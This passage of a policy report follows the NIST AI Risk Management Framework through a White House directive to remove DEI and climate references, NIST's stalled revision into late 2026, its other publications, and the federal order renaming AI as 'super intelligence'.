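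The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, and MEASURE 2.11 would help an organization find such discrimination. OMB lets agencies ask vendors for the results of bias tests. If NIST read "DEI" broadly and removed MEASURE 2.11, it would drop a practice that the administration's procurement policy relies on.

Supporters of the directive have a stronger case against GOVERN 3 itself. NIST explicitly made DEI a priority in a federal document, and an elected administration can reasonably decide to stop recommending this. NIST argues that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly and so notice more risks. That is plausible, but NIST cites no study for it in the framework.

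The case for the instruction on climate change is weaker. AI RMF 1.0 does not mention climate change, and the free speech heading does not justify removing the environmental guidance. NIST lists energy use among the risks that AI shares with other software, and a company may want to track it simply because electricity is expensive.

### The case against it

NIST's 2023 explanation for diverse teams is also an argument against the wide edit. If people with different backgrounds notice different problems, an organization that stops looking for such people may miss risks that have nothing to do with DEI. The narrow edit avoids this because it leaves GOVERN 3.1 in place. The compromise would also keep most of the benefit, unless demographic differences reveal problems that differences in training and experience do not.

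Hickok writes about procurement, but one of her points also applies to the AI RMF. LLMs reflect the most common views in their training data, so they are biased from the start, and a developer cannot remove that bias by declaring a model neutral. She concludes that buyers need to know where the data came from and how the developer trained and tested the model. This is a good argument for keeping MEASURE 2.11, whatever one thinks of DEI, but not for keeping the two phrases that the directive actually covers, since neither tells an organization how to test for bias.

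Another objection is procedural. In 2023 NIST promised to develop and update the AI RMF through an open, consensus-based process to which all stakeholders could contribute. It expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. The White House decided on three deletions before any such review, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. If NIST removes only two phrases, the harm would be small, and it could still ask for comments on how to replace them. The objection becomes more serious if NIST removes whole practices, because companies have built their own procedures around the framework and would reasonably expect a say.

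## The unfinished revision and NIST's new priorities, August 2025 to December 2026

By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the directive, NIST had not released a revised AI RMF or, as far as public records show, a draft of one. It had confirmed several times that a revision was under way, but Version 1.0 remained the current edition.

### Where the revision stands

NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) on December 16, 2025, according to National Law Review. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a separate document from the AI RMF, to AI. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a post on a website about risk programs, quotes NIST's early confirmation in the draft that the AI RMF "is currently in revision and will be included in a future version", apparently meaning a future version of the profile.

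On March 27, 2026, NIST officials described the agency's AI work to its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. In the slides, NIST (2026) quoted the directive among the Action Plan's requests and listed "Revised NIST AI RMF" without a date in a closing list of future work. The same slides included a schedule for a project on detecting deepfakes, with a first test kit due in September. The minutes, NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026), record a long AI presentation but do not mention the revision.

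Notices then appeared across NIST's websites. By June the agency's main page for the framework said that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August the resource center's copy of the executive summary carried a longer notice. In it, NIST cited the Action Plan, named the three subjects and warned that the pages might change as new versions became available. The 2023 summary below the notice was unchanged. It still warns of risks to the planet, calls sustainability a core concept of responsible AI and says that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes. GOVERN 3 was also intact in July. NIST appears to be keeping the old text in place until a complete replacement is ready.

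NIST still promises to update the Playbook about twice a year, but at the end of August it said on the same page that the next update would follow the revision of the framework.

The revision has now taken almost as long as the original framework. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the earlier schedule: a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, drafts in March and August 2022, and the finished framework in January 2023. More than 240 organizations contributed. After 16 months, no concept paper or draft of the revision has surfaced, although the public had seen a concept paper and two drafts of the original by its 13th month. NIST last updated its schedule page in March 2025, before the directive, so the page's lack of newer entries means little.

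NIST has not publicly explained the delay. Deleting two phrases would take little time, so either the agency is planning a larger revision or it has given this one a low priority. Some evidence supports each explanation. In the March slides, NIST grouped the revised framework with other resources meant to "advance Administration priorities", which could involve more than deletions. But ITL, the NIST laboratory that leads the framework, had lost nearly a quarter of its staff. NIST also had no permanent director at the time of the March meeting. Craig Burkhardt, who had been acting director for 14 months, told the committee that he had concentrated on operations rather than the agency's long-term scientific agenda.

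NIST had originally planned to revise the framework based on how well it performed. Its roadmap for version 1.0, which was still online in July 2026, proposed working with users and experts in program evaluation to measure that performance, and using the results in later versions. A long wait would be reasonable if NIST combines this work with the directive, but nothing it has published about the revision mentions such an evaluation.

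### Posts about versions 1.1 and 2.0

Several websites describe newer versions of the AI RMF, but none of their claims can be traced to a NIST release. *NIST AI RMF 1.1 (Risk Management Framework)* (2026), an online technical guide, dates version 1.1 to December 2024 and says that it added a section on generative AI. This may be a mistaken reference to the separate Generative AI Profile. The guide also says that Order 14110 makes the framework mandatory for government contracts, although Trump had revoked that order 15 months before the guide's date.

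CallSphere's company post *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* announces a draft 2.0 dated April 8, 2026, with a profile for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). NIST's own page lists only a concept note on critical infrastructure, released on April 7. The post also discusses the implications for "Washington DC, IL", so CallSphere probably generated it from a template.

The post that quotes the Cyber AI Profile is more careful. It has "AI RMF 1.1" in its title but describes a revision in progress. The title may reflect an assumption that a limited edit would become version 1.1, which would fit NIST's numbering rules. NIST has not said which number it will use.

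### Changes to the resource center

No complete copy of the resource center (AIRC) from before 2025 is available, so a comparison has to rely on NIST's launch notice and press coverage for the earlier site. The 2026 entries in this table come from dated copies of individual pages.

| Part of AIRC | 2023 | June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center | "NIST AI Resource Center" on the home page; the full name on the "About" page |
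| Purpose given on the home page | Support for trustworthy and responsible AI | Support for applying the AI RMF and for testing AI |
| Use cases | Still to come in September | Published |
| Events page | Planned | Not in the site menu |
| Framework text | Version 1.0 | Version 1.0, with notices about the revision |

Nextgov/FCW's *NIST Debuts Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center* (2023) quotes the home page's original description, in which NIST promised to support everyone involved in developing and deploying "trustworthy and responsible AI technologies". By September 2026 NIST had dropped that phrase from the description and emphasized documents and software tools for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The change looks political at first, because NIST had also dropped responsible AI from its research consortium's objectives in 2025.

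However, the date of the change is unknown, and NIST did not apply it consistently. In July 2026 NIST still used the full name on the "About" page and still hoped for technologies that benefit everyone "in a fair and equitable manner". A redesign of the home page could explain the difference just as well as an order to remove the words.

Most of the other differences are additions. FedTech's *NIST’s Newest Research Center Helping Agencies Understand AI Risks* (2023) described use cases as "on the horizon", and NIST has since published them. On August 14, 2025, three weeks after the directive, NIST added two crosswalks to international standards to AIRC, a revised one for ISO/IEC 23894 and a new one for ISO/IEC 42005. NIST also kept a 2023 document on the list that compares the AI RMF with the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The home page now features a 2025 edition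 of the plan for global engagement on AI standards, which NIST first wrote under Order 14110.

NIST made a clearer political edit on its main website. In January 2025 it explained on the framework's page that it had developed the Generative AI Profile partly to fulfill Biden's now-revoked order. By June 2026 NIST had removed that explanation from the page, though it still recommended the profile there.

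### What NIST published in the meantime

The revision is a small part of NIST's work under the Action Plan. In its March slides, NIST counted more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, over 25 of which name the agency. It matched many of those to projects at ITL or at its AI institute, then still called CAISI. NIST has issued several documents since then.

| Date in 2026 | Work | NIST unit | Link to the Action Plan |
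|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure | ITL | No specific request identified |
| May 14 and November 2 | Workshop on AI incidents, then a report (IR 8621) | Cybersecurity and Privacy Program | NIST cites the plan as the motive |
| July 27 (date reported) | AI Technology Evaluation platform | Unclear | Fits the request to develop the science of evaluation |
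| November 9 | Draft on adversarial machine learning (SP 2400-102) | Cybersecurity and Privacy Program | No specific request identified |
| November 24 | Draft on measuring how much AI helps its users (SP 2400-801) | The AI institute | Fits the request for evaluation guidelines |

Only the concept note builds directly on the AI RMF. NIST plans a profile that suggests specific practices for critical infrastructure operators to consider when they use AI. Biden's plan for this sector might have led to mandatory rules, but the new profile would be voluntary. The profile's working title includes "Trustworthy AI", so NIST has not abandoned the framework's main concept. NIST is also extending version 1.0 while preparing to replace it.

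More than 400 people attended the May workshop on incidents. NIST's summary of the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST proposes to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, and to clarify what model developers, deployers and users should each do. This would fill a gap in the AI RMF. Under GOVERN 4.3, an organization should be able to identify incidents and share information about them, but the subcategory gives no procedure.

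The evaluation work could also support the measure function, which leaves the choice of tests to each organization. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Evaluators usually keep such data private so that developers cannot easily train models on the test questions. In August NIST also sought comments on a general method for evaluations. ANSI (2026), the private body that coordinates US standards, describes it as a "TEVV-Athlon", in which an AI system goes through a series of events that each produce data about the qualities an evaluator wants to measure. NIST intends the method to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent.

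The two November drafts cover security and the effects of AI on its users. In the first, NIST (2026) classifies attacks on machine learning systems and the defenses against them, with a focus on agents. Comments are due by December 18. The second, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), is about uplift, or how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Researchers often measure uplift to judge whether a model would help someone carry out an attack. Comments on this draft are due by February 22, 2027.

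Before these drafts, CAISI had reached agreements with three leading AI developers, drafted guidance on automated evaluations, and received about 400 responses to a request for information on the security of AI agents, according to the March slides. The institute was also preparing guidelines against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Some of this work is relevant to the AI RMF's advice on safety and security, but none of the 2026 publications in the table is mainly about fairness, privacy or environmental impact.

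NIST was evidently able to write new guidance and hold public comment periods during these months. Staff losses may have slowed the revision, but they do not fully explain why the framework has no public draft when several newer projects do.

### From "AI" to "SI"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the change as the start of an era. The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other nonstatutory documents. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*.

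The order defines super intelligence as whatever falls under "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, and it leaves that legal definition unchanged. The section covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, a definition broad enough to include an email spam filter. Trump gave his science and technology adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing references to AI, in legislation that only Congress could enact.

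In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses human ability, and many experts regard it as hypothetical. Under the order, the same word covers ordinary software. A company that runs a simple hiring tool might therefore wrongly conclude that guidance on "SI" does not apply to it.

NIST adopted the term "super intelligence" quickly but inconsistently. By September 30 it had retitled its main AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence with cybersecurity and privacy as a risk management field. NIST also used "SI" in the title of its report on the May workshop, held four months before the order. Other agencies have been inconsistent too. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand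 causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports both the old and new terms on State Department and Energy Department pages.

NIST's document numbers also appear to be changing. AI Standards Hub lists the 2023 edition of the report on adversarial machine learning as NIST AI 100-2, while the November draft is SP 2400-102. NIST has not publicly explained the new series, but removing "AI" from the numbers would be consistent with the order. The AI RMF is NIST AI 100-1, so if NIST follows the same pattern, the revised framework could become SP 2400-101, with "SI" in its title. Version 1.0 can keep its name because it is an existing document.

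### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, apparently because of the order, and its new full name includes "Super Intelligence". The exact date is unclear, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12.

The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, a technology news site. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Neither the White House nor Commerce immediately responded to Reuters.

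The reported plan was about the officials, and Reuters still described CAISSI as a Commerce Department unit. The plan would give the White House closer control over the testing of advanced models. CAISSI has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for these tests. CBS News reported in September that the framework was final but unpublished. It is separate from the AI RMF, which ITL continues to lead.

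### What a revision would mean for users

An organization that follows version 1.0 has no reason to change its procedures yet. The amount of work the revision requires will depend partly on whether NIST renumbers the categories. If NIST rewords GOVERN 3 but keeps its number, existing crosswalks and company policies will need only small corrections. If it deletes GOVERN 3 and renumbers the categories after it, every document that refers to GOVERN 4, 5 or 6 will need checking.

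A revision could matter more where state laws point companies to the AI RMF, though its effect would depend on how each law refers to the framework. If a law names version 1.0, a company could continue to rely on the 2023 text, but if it refers to the latest version, NIST's edits could change what the company must do without a new vote by the legislature. In that case, the White House would have influenced a state standard by asking for changes to voluntary federal guidance.

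This would hardly matter if the edit were narrow, but after a wide one a company might stop assessing environmental impact and still satisfy a law that refers to the latest version of the framework. The company would still have to obey the state's other laws, including those against discrimination.

A new title could also cause legal disputes. If a law cites the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework" by name and NIST publishes a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework", someone may dispute whether the new document is a later version of the old one. NIST could prevent this by stating that it is. Both terms will probably stay in use for some time, since California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.
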